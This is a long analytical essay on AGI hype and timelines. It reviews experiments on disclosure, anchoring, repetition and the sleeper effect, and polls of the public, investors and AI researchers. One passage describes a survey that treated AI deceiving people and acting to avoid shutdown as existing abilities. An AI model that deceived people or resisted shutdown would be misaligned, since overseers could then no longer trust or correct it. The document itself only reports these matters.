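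He is persuasive about vagueness but less so about AGI itself. He acknowledges that experts disagree about whether AGI is possible, yet later calls it a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", which assumes the answer. He also wrote that AGI is always just out of reach, but a year later Brockman and Huang said it had arrived. He could reply that they were no longer vague about the date but were still vague about the definition. But if deep hype covers both promises that are always postponed and promises that the speaker declares fulfilled, it is hard to think of an event that would count against the theory.

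### What documents can show

Reading documents is a good way to learn how people build a promise and what they use it for, such as how a mission statement turned into a profit target in a contract. It is less useful for finding out who believed the promise. Altman's testimony shows how he described AGI to senators, but a researcher would have to ask them whether they believed him. Even asking may not be enough, because the scientists Brown and Michael studied sounded sure or unsure depending on their audience.

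Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for selecting his documents, and he used ChatGPT to help find some of them. He doesn't compare how many statements fit his argument with how many don't. He also dates an open letter calling for a pause in AI training to six days after Altman's Senate hearing in May 2023, but the letter came out in March. The error is small, but it affects his account of how the two events set off a wave of press coverage.

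Comparing the dates of forecasts and funding rounds could test his claim that timelines often shift with funding cycles, but he doesn't make that comparison. The retreat after GPT-5 suggests that funding is not the whole explanation.

Van Lente's cycle fits funded promises that succeed as well as those that fail, because both produce much the same speeches, budgets and contracts. Finding the cycle in AGI is therefore not evidence that the promise of AGI will fail. To learn which promises raise money and which come true, researchers would need to compare many technologies, including those that nobody funded.

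### Critics and reporters who spread the claims

People who warn about a technology can also spread the promises made about it. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", which *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's claims about its product's power, then warns about that power. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious for supposedly steering voters with personality profiles. Its product turned out to be "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores, so critics who feared its power had repeated its sales pitch.

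Criti-hype can also lead to bad rules. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses software that supposedly reads emotions from faces or voices. A law that assumes the software works and restricts only a few alarming uses supports the makers' claims and may encourage employers to use the software in hiring. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners persuaded lawmakers to address the harm that emotion-reading software was already doing.

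Journalists have their own reasons to repeat frightening claims. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have competed so well for attention. Vice's podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, opens by admitting that the outlet's own technology desk is often fond of such stories. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) says that some researchers also exaggerate, crediting AI systems with understanding or even sentience without good evidence.

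Vinsel's term "criti-hype" applies to critics who take the power of the technology for granted, not to every critic who repeats a claim about it. TechSpot printed Huang's announcement to mock it, and Bender and Hanna discuss AGI at length to deny that the term means anything. They may still make the idea more familiar, but they don't vouch for it.

Some of those critics may be right, since a warning, like a forecast, can be true and still profit a company. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, argued in *Time* magazine that the world should shut down AI development altogether. His article may have made OpenAI's models look more impressive to some readers, but that doesn't affect whether he was right about the danger. By contrast, critics could dismiss Cambridge Analytica's claimed powers because someone had compared its scores with people's real personalities.

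Dismissing an AGI warning as criti-hype before anyone has checked what the systems can do assumes that they can't do much. Reporters can avoid this assumption by telling readers which parts of a warning rest on a company's word and which on outside tests. If they dropped every warning that might help an AI company's sales, they would drop the accurate ones too.

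## What controlled experiments show about distrusted claims

Reporters who warn readers that a company profits from its own forecast rely on them to make good use of the warning. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do, though mostly with trivia, advertisements and jars of coins. The researchers usually know the right answer and decide who hears which claim, so they can measure how much a claim changes the judgments of people who have good reason to distrust it.

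### Noticing a sales motive

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Friestad and Wright pointed out that researchers had long ignored what audiences know about the people trying to persuade them. They proposed that people learn how sellers operate and use this knowledge to cope with each new attempt. A customer who recognises a tactic considers whether it is fair and effective, and adjusts her opinion of the product and the seller. She may still accept the claim, just as employers often hire applicants whose CVs they know are polished.

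In 2000 Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied how people judge a salesperson. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of marketing notes, people's suspicions depended on how easily a sales motive came to mind and how much attention they could spare. When the motive was obvious, even shoppers busy with the purchase thought the salesperson less sincere. When it was less obvious, busy shoppers trusted the salesperson more than onlookers did.

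Jensen Huang has an obvious motive for announcing AGI, so most people who think about it will probably notice. But Campbell and Kirmani measured opinions of the salesperson, and a reader can think less of Huang and still expect AGI sooner after reading his post.

Adding a weak claim to a strong pitch may not arouse suspicion either. In an experiment reported in *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, some people read two strong claims and others read the same two plus a weak one. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the longer pitch seemed no more heavy-handed, and it persuaded people about as well. Only 44 people read the positive pitch with the weak claim added, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. If the result holds more widely, a company that presents two solid test scores loses little by also declaring AGI.

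### Correcting for a known conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, measured how much people correct for an adviser's motive. They assigned 147 students to be either estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins, or advisers, who suggested values to them. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. One group of estimators received a note in bold type saying that their adviser gained from high guesses.

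The note disclosing the conflict increased both the advisers' exaggeration and the estimators' errors. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. Advisers who gained from high guesses inflated their own estimates by $3.32 when estimators didn't know about the conflict, and by $7.10 when they did. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

A flaw in the experiment was that nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. The warned estimators' guesses averaged $18.14, only two cents below the true average, but they did badly because their individual guesses varied so widely.

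The researchers fixed this with a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had a photograph, a map and a description of each house. Their advisers also had the house's tax valuation and the prices of similar homes nearby. Estimators kept the same adviser for all four houses, so an adviser could lose the estimator's trust. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for an average of about $190,000.

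| | Adviser gains from accuracy, and says so | Adviser gains from high estimates, and doesn't say so | Adviser gains from high estimates, and says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $200,529 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's answer | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

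Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest exaggerated by about $52,000, and estimators took off only about $26,000. Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, and they took off $14,000 more than when they didn't know of the conflict, but the advice was also $19,000 higher. The increase in the estimators' answers could be due to chance, but the fall in their earnings was statistically significant.

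Cain thinks advisers exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected listeners to discount what they said and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both mechanisms in later experiments. Stein's signal-jamming model predicts the first, but investors in that model correct by the right amount, whereas these estimators corrected by only about half as much as they should have. If listeners treated an AGI forecast the same way, an executive who took eight years off his private estimate would leave them expecting AGI about four years earlier than he does.

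The comparison has limits. Everyone already knows what AI executives sell, so a new disclosure rule would change little for them. The relevant finding is therefore the estimators' weak correction. The estimators also heard from only one adviser, while anyone curious about AGI can look up the views of skeptics such as Gary Marcus.

Other laboratory experiments have found disclosure more helpful. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Listeners don't get that clarity when an executive believes his own forecast. Some researchers think feedback limits the harm in real life, but in Cain's experiments people did no better after they began to learn the true values. They had only two or three rounds to learn, though people have had even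 less feedback on AGI forecasts.

### Why a number is hard to ignore

An AGI timeline usually contains a date, and people find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, and offered prizes for accuracy. Before answering, the students considered a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down.

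Answers were about 0.7 standard deviations higher after high suggestions than after low ones. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.8 large. The warnings made no significant difference.

Numbers from an interested party also sway people when more is at stake. Cain describes a mock trial in which the plaintiff's lawyer asked for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million in damages. The judge told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one.

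Someone who has never thought about when AGI might arrive has less to go on than those jurors, who had the facts of a case. If she hears "2027" and picks a later date to allow for salesmanship, her estimate still starts from 2027. Anchoring on a sceptic's late date would pull her estimate the other way, so the effect depends on whose numbers she hears most.

### Repetition

In a typical experiment on repetition, people read statements that few of them could check from memory. Later they rate the truth of those statements and some new ones, and they tend to rate the repeated ones higher. This is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

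Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations, or about 55 per cent. Repetition can therefore slightly sway a listener who is undecided about AGI, but it is unlikely to convince a firm sceptic.

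Repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people who know it is false. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found this effect with statements that contradicted things people knew, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people often go by how easily a sentence reads before they consult their memory.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. It reanalysed seven data sets, including those of Fazio and colleagues, and found that they fitted the idea that people consult their knowledge first about as well as they fitted the earlier explanation. In a new experiment, 198 people judged 120 statements, half of which they had seen before. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in implausible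 ones by 0.17. This pattern fitted the idea that people consult their knowledge first, and it shows that knowledge weakens the effect without removing it. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people who hear a predicted date have no such knowledge to consult.

In 1992 Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci played people statements in male and female voices and told them that speakers of one sex were lying. They concluded that familiarity and memory of the source affect belief separately. People who remember that a liar made a statement will believe it less, but if they forget the source, the statement's familiarity may lead them to believe it more than one they have never heard.

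Ye and colleagues' results suggest that distrust counters the effect of repetition on belief better when it is specific. When people first encountered a statement with some sign that it was false, they later rated it as less true, on average, than a new statement. Signs that the source was unreliable reduced the effect of repetition by about 0.73 standard deviations, more than enough to cancel it, though that figure comes from only 16 measurements. General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no clear difference.

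Most warnings about AGI hype are general. A reader who has heard that AI companies exaggerate is in much the same position as a study participant who has heard that some statements are false. A note beside the forecast itself, such as "Musk's last date for this passed without it happening", might help her more. Repetition also has less effect when people have to judge a statement's truth the first time they see it. The effect was 0.10 in that case, compared with 0.47 when people simply read the statement, as most people do with AGI forecasts.

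Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, so repeating the critics' claim that "AGI is just marketing" should also make people believe it more.

### Forgetting who made the claim

A warning may also wear off. People who learn that a message comes from a source they distrust believe it less at first, but they may forget the source sooner than the message and then believe the message more. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. In 2004 Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the available experiments in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that it happened mainly when the message contained strong arguments and the reason for distrust made a strong impression at first. The rise in belief was larger when people were willing and able to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for distrust after receiving the message.

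Some of these conditions hold for AGI claims. A reader who saw Huang's announcement on Fox Business and then TechSpot's complaint the next day got the warning after the message. But Huang's post contained no argument. The effect seems more likely for claims that come with impressive test results, as OpenAI's did when it released GPT-6 Astra.

The sleeper effect is also weaker when the speaker is famous. Headlines about AGI nearly always name the speaker, so people find it hard to forget the source of a claim that Huang or Sam Altman keeps making. They may forget the source more easily once the claim is no longer tied to a name and is just a general impression that AGI is expected around 2030.

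The effect of a warning can fade quickly. *The continued influence effect and situation models* used a 45-minute delay in its experiment to let the immediate effect of a source's credibility disappear. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, warnings on fake political news reduced partisan bias only briefly.

Forgetting the source probably doesn't explain much of the effect of repetition, however. If it did, the effect should grow over time, as *The Trajectory of Truth* explains, but if people are responding to ease of reading, it should shrink. In Ye and colleagues' data, the effect averaged 0.46 when people rated the statements immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. The rise from later the same day to within a week was statistically significant after adjusting for other differences between the studies, so forgetting the source may play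 some part, but the effect did not keep growing. For AGI timelines, this suggests that a steady supply of new forecasts matters more than old ones slowly regaining credibility.

### Predicting what one hopes for

In the experiments so far, listeners had no reason to prefer one answer to another, except that accurate answers paid more. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Guy Mayraz gave participants a reason to hope for a particular answer. They looked at a chart of past prices and predicted a later one. Those playing farmers earned more if the price turned out high, and those playing bakers earned more if it turned out low. All of them also earned a bonus for an accurate prediction, and their predictions did not affect the price.

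The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, although both saw the same charts. A cautious farmer would have predicted a low price, to make sure he earned something if prices turned out low. Larger bonuses for accuracy did not remove the difference.

Nobody was trying to persuade the farmers of anything, so people can arrive at a convenient forecast without hearing a sales pitch. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company is in a similar position, and his belief that AGI is near may have little to do with what his chief executive says. The result also supports Bénabou's assumption that people shift their beliefs towards what they want to be true. Testing his stronger claim, that denial spreads between colleagues, would require an experiment in which participants' mistakes affect each other.

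Wishful thinking can't explain why people who expect to lose from AGI also believe it is near. A translator who fears for her job is in the bakers' position, so wishful thinking would lead her to put the date later than the evidence warrants.

### Following other people's choices

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested social proof on a large scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split among eight versions of the site and also saw how often earlier visitors to their version had downloaded each song. The download counts in every version started at zero.

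When visitors could see the counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. The most popular song differed from version to version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but how the others did depended largely on luck.

Salganik and Watts then tested false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). Partway through an experiment, they reversed the download counts for some visitors, so that the least popular song appeared most popular. Many songs then gained or lost popularity in line with their false counts, a small case of a performative expectation. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

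These results bear more on AI products than on AGI timelines. A manager who sees that her competitors have all bought an AI system may try that one first, as visitors tried the songs at the top of the list. She can find out whether the system is any good by using it, but she can't find out that way whether AGI will arrive by 2030. False popularity may therefore last longer for a forecast than for a song. However, the visitors were choosing free songs to enjoy, not stating beliefs. Someone who copies a choice of music may be more careful about copying a belief, or a purchase that costs millions.

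### Trading above a known value

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams asked in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988) whether a bubble can form without any uncertainty about what an asset is worth. In the best-known version of their experiment, a share pays a dividend at the end of each of 15 trading periods and is then worthless. The dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, so it averages 24 cents. As all the traders know, the share is therefore worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start and 24 cents in the last period.

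In 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Bubbles were less common when the traders had taken part in earlier markets, but they still occurred.

The buyers might have knowingly overpaid in the hope of reselling at a higher price, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. To test this explanation, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott made resale impossible in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (2001) by letting each participant either buy or sell, but not both. Prices still rose above the value of the dividends, so some buyers overpaid even though they could not resell.

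This weakens the case that riding a bubble explains every overpriced share. Some people who call AI shares overpriced and buy them anyway may have no plan to sell. But Lei and colleagues also found that much of the trading happened because participants had nothing else to do, and that they traded less in the first market when they could also use a second. Real investors can ignore AI shares, so people probably buy overpriced shares more readily in the laboratory than in real markets.

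Traders in these markets overpriced shares without hearing any speeches or grand predictions, so overpricing doesn't require hype. The experiments can't show how much hype adds, because participants could calculate exactly what their shares were worth, whereas investors in AI have to form a view of the future first.

### Testing an AGI timeline directly

None of the experiments described so far used an AGI timeline. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer. Its participants had either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work experience. They rated their agreement with statements about AI, read one of several short texts, and rated the statements again. None of the texts changed their views significantly. A short text could have more effect on people who have never considered the subject. The experiment also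 varied the text but not the speaker, so it can't show whether specialists discount what a company says.

A fairly simple experiment could vary the speaker. Researchers would define AGI by a concrete test and ask people how likely a system is to pass it within five years. Before answering, one group would read no forecast, and three groups would read that AGI is three years away. Of those three, one would learn that the forecast came from the head of an AI company, another would also read what he stands to gain, and the third would learn that it came from a scientist with no stake in AI. To detect an effect as small as the effect of repetition on headlines, the researchers would need about 540 people in each group, or roughly 2,200 in all.

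If people discounted the executive's forecast completely, those who read it would give the same answers as those who read nothing. If their answers shifted towards the forecast, they might be gullible, or they might reasonably assume that he has seen unreleased systems. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding a forecast that can be checked within months, such as a score on a particular test, and seeing whether the people who trusted the executive were more accurate. They could also ask everyone again a month later to look for a sleeper effect.

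Experiments should measure more than belief. Participants could also guess each other's estimates of when AGI will arrive, and divide a small payment between cash and a fund of AI shares. If an executive's AGI forecast changed those guesses and investments but not participants' own estimates, it would be influencing them through what they expect of each other, as in Keynes's newspaper competition.

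In the house-price experiment, a bad estimate cost a participant a few dollars at most. A pension fund deciding whether to buy AI shares has far more reason to check a forecast and can pay people to do it. But its managers also have a reason to buy that the participants lacked, because their clients will compare them with other funds.

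## What the public, investors and researchers say in surveys

Only about a quarter of Americans polled in September 2026 agreed that AI leaders' warnings of human extinction were marketing, though critics of AI hype tend to assume that most people distrust AI executives. Experiments can show how people treat a claim once they distrust the speaker, but not how many people distrust AI executives.

People had fresh reasons to think about the question that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated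 fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk then called for slower development.

### How many people suspect marketing

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter chose neither answer. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the sceptics "a loud minority".

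Public First also asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent significant, 26 per cent moderate, and 22 per cent very small or nonexistent. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the total for the first three answers as 63 per cent, which other outlets rounded up to two-thirds.

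The totals can't show whether the people who suspect marketing also fear AI. The 26 per cent who suspected marketing and the 63 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk add up to less than 100, so the two groups may not overlap at all. It is equally possible that everyone who suspected marketing also saw at least a moderate risk. Only a breakdown of the risk answers by what people thought of the leaders' sincerity would show how many did both.

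The question was also about danger rather than dates. Warning customers that a product may kill them is an unusual way to sell it, so people may find such a warning more sincere than a promise that AGI will arrive by 2028. The share who regard AGI timelines as marketing could therefore be well above 26 per cent.

### Distrusting the leaders and believing in the technology

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported much more distrust. Seventy-four per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. Yet 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

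These two totals show that at least 47 per cent of Americans, give or take a point for rounding, both distrusted the people building AI and worried about what they might build. Since 73 per cent were concerned, 27 per cent were not. Even if all of those 27 per cent distrusted the leaders, the other 47 of the 74 per cent who distrusted them must have been concerned.

In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78 per cent said that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 71 per cent said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Those shares add up to 149 per cent, so at least 49 per cent must have said both.

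Distrust of the people in charge of AI is consistent with belief in the technology's power, and here the two support each other. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may distrust its owners precisely because she believes the plant could explode. If she thought it was harmless, she would have less reason to care who ran it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

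People also have evidence other than what executives say. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in March 2026 that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. In July, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI was better or worse than people at answering several kinds of question. For questions that need complex reasoning, 33 per cent thought AI was better and 28 per cent thought it was worse. Those who used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above people. They may have formed this view by using it, or they may use it because they already thought well of it.

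These polls did not ask about AI leaders' forecasts, so low trust in the leaders does not mean that people discount the forecasts. Gallup (2026) found that young adults had become more sceptical about businesses' use of AI, but a person could distrust how AI companies behave and still believe the dates their chief executives give.

Answers about the speed of AI development suggest that few people think AI is only hype. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Some of the 64 per cent may have been thinking of data centres, or of managers rushing AI into their workplaces, but people who thought AI was making no progress would be unlikely to say it was developing too fast.

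### When people expect it

In the autumn of 2025, the research firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults when they expected advanced AI to arrive. The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on such AI. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 per cent expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

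The pollsters described expert-level AI as systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. About half the public therefore appeared to have a timeline as short as those of the most optimistic executives.

But respondents first read a description of expert-level AI, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces. The description listed seven impressive things the technology would do, from running original research projects to drafting contracts, and said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working to build it. Someone who had never considered the matter therefore read a short pitch for the technology before being asked when it would arrive. The first answer option was "already exists", so the 49 per cent presumably includes people who thought expert-level AI had arrived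 by 2025.

The institute that sponsored the poll says people saw superhuman AI as "slightly farther off", while the pollsters at Bryson Gillette say people thought its timeline "much longer". People had also read that many researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, but few agreed with those researchers, so they weren't simply repeating what they had read.

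Bryson Gillette tested what people knew about AI by asking which of 16 things it could already do, and the results cast some doubt on the idea that short timelines spread through trust in the companies. The 15 per cent with the lowest scores trusted AI executives and engineers for guidance on safety as much as they trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits. They also favoured technology companies to decide how advanced AI should develop. Yet they were the least likely to expect expert-level AI. Only 59 per cent thought anyone would develop it, compared with 86 per cent of the highest scorers, who put their trust in university researchers.

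Part of that gap comes from the test, which counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone inclined to think AI is capable would score well on those items and would also expect more of it later.

The pattern was different when people rated their own knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 59 per cent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, compared with 70 per cent of those who claimed a working knowledge. This roughly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people closest to a technology have more doubts about it. But the self-declared experts generally held views like those of people who scored badly on the test, so many of them may not have been close to the technology.

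A 2018 survey makes it doubtful that recent hype gave the public its short timelines. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports how likely Americans thought it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answer for ten years, or by 2028, was 54 per cent. The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had heard an executive forecast AGI.

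By 2025, after seven years of announcements, about half the public expected expert-level AI by 2027. This isn't strictly comparable with the 2018 figure, which is a typical person's probability rather than the share of people who chose a date. Many people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. Still, if AGI talk had brought the public's expected dates forward over those years, one would expect the 2018 answers to be much more cautious than they were.

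The survey question closest to whether the AI industry is overhyped is about investment. YouGov (2026) found in February that majorities of Americans had little trust in AI and thought companies were investing too much in it. People may give the second answer because they expect AI to disappoint or because they expect it to work well enough to take their jobs, and the result doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

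### Answers that cost nothing

People can tell a pollster that humanity may be doomed without having to act on it. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, a magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as one of those issues.

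By subtraction, only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and named AI as one of their top two issues. Most voters who named AI must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs. Those who expected extinction but didn't name AI may still care about it. They could name only two issues, and someone who expects a catastrophe in forty years may sensibly put this month's rent first. Others may think no politician can do anything about it. But it is hard to believe that a quarter of voters expected extinction as firmly as they would believe a cancer diagnosis.

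People's answers also depend heavily on what exactly the pollster asks, as the questions about extinction show.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | Are you concerned that AI could end the human race? | 37% concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
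| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The questions are paraphrased, and the first result comes from the Future of Life Institute's summary. Some of the rise between the first row and the last may reflect a real change in opinion, because AI improved a great deal in those 18 months and the September polls followed the Anthropic dispute. But a voter who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could truthfully call it a moderate risk, say she is very concerned, and deny that it is likely, so she would count as a believer in two of these polls and a sceptic in Jain's.

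Individuals change their answers more than the totals suggest. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 people who answered the same questions twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years barely moved, from 42 to 39 per cent. But the correlation between each person's first and second answers about AI's impact was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some people had presumably learned something between the two surveys, while others probably had no settled view and made one up each time. People without a settled view would still give an AGI date if asked, but they would not have been planning around it.

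Opinion can harden when AI affects where people live. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same four months. Residents who attend a planning meeting are acting on their views of AI, perhaps because they take the companies' plans seriously.

### Fund managers who see a bubble and keep their shares

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. In November 2025, 53 per cent of them said AI stocks were in a bubble, but the managers' cash holdings were very low, which means they had invested nearly all of their clients' money. In June 2026, 56 per cent called the rally in share prices a boom, and the managers as a group were still overweight in shares.

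A manager is overweight in shares when they make up more of her fund than of her benchmark, the standard portfolio clients judge her against. If the benchmark is 60 per cent shares and she holds 66 per cent, she is overweight by six points. Surveys usually report a net figure for the whole group, which is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. If 55 per cent are overweight, 15 per cent are underweight and the rest match the benchmark, the group is a net 40 per cent overweight, even though nearly half of its members are not overweight.

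Some managers who said there was a bubble but held little cash may be staying invested to profit from it, or because they fear losing clients.

Other managers could give the same pair of answers without either motive. One might avoid AI companies and be overweight in banks and drug makers, although this takes some effort because the largest AI companies make up so much of the usual benchmarks. Another might think AI shares are overpriced by 10 per cent, call that a bubble, and decide that selling isn't worth the trading costs. The managers who saw a bubble may also not have been the ones buying, since 47 per cent of managers in November did not say that AI stocks were in one.

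The change from "bubble" to "boom" also does not show that managers changed their minds. A boom is a period of fast growth, and a manager can use the word whether they expect it to last or to end badly.

The two answers also don't show what managers think about AGI, since a manager may expect it by 2030 and think AI shares far too expensive, or think it fifty years away and the shares cheap. The bank could learn more by asking managers whether they would still buy AI shares if they couldn't sell them for ten years. Evidence of what managers do with real money, rather than what they report, has to come from trading and prices.

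### Researchers

AI researchers are better placed than fund managers to judge the technology. Most also have less to gain from any particular date for AGI than a chief executive does, though many depend on enthusiasm about AI for their grants and jobs. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a 2025 report, and 76 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

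That figure, which critics often cite against short timelines, comes from a question about how AGI might be reached, not when. A researcher can doubt that bigger versions of today's models will be enough and still expect someone to find what is missing within five years.

Progress since the survey counts against one common reading of it, that current methods were already close to their limit. AI agents have taken over much of the coding at Anthropic, according to Amodei, and GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The survey's literal answer about scaling has not been disproved, because nobody has shown that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Companies have also changed their training methods as well as enlarging their models, so even if AGI arrived, researchers could disagree about whether scaling had produced it.

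The best-known survey of researchers' dates has gone out of date faster. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presents it as news because it appeared in a journal in 2025, but the researchers answered in 2023, before there were useful coding agents. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task without help by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had produced a date of 2060. Since the average moved 13 years in one year, the 2023 result is a poor guide to what the same researchers would say three years later.

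The researchers' answers, like the public's, depended on wording. They gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the date for every occupation at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. The 69-year gap shows that the researchers have not worked out a date they would defend. They were more pessimistic on another question, and that doubt has held up better. Only 5 per cent expected that by 2028 leading models would truthfully explain their reasoning in ways people can understand.

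The newest forecasts come mostly from individuals. In early 2026, Amodei gave even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, and two *AI 2027* authors moved their dates earlier at about the same time. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years implies at least as high a chance that AI able to do so will exist by then. These people follow the field closely, but they are not a representative sample of it, and people who make forecasts in public have long given earlier dates than those who answer surveys.

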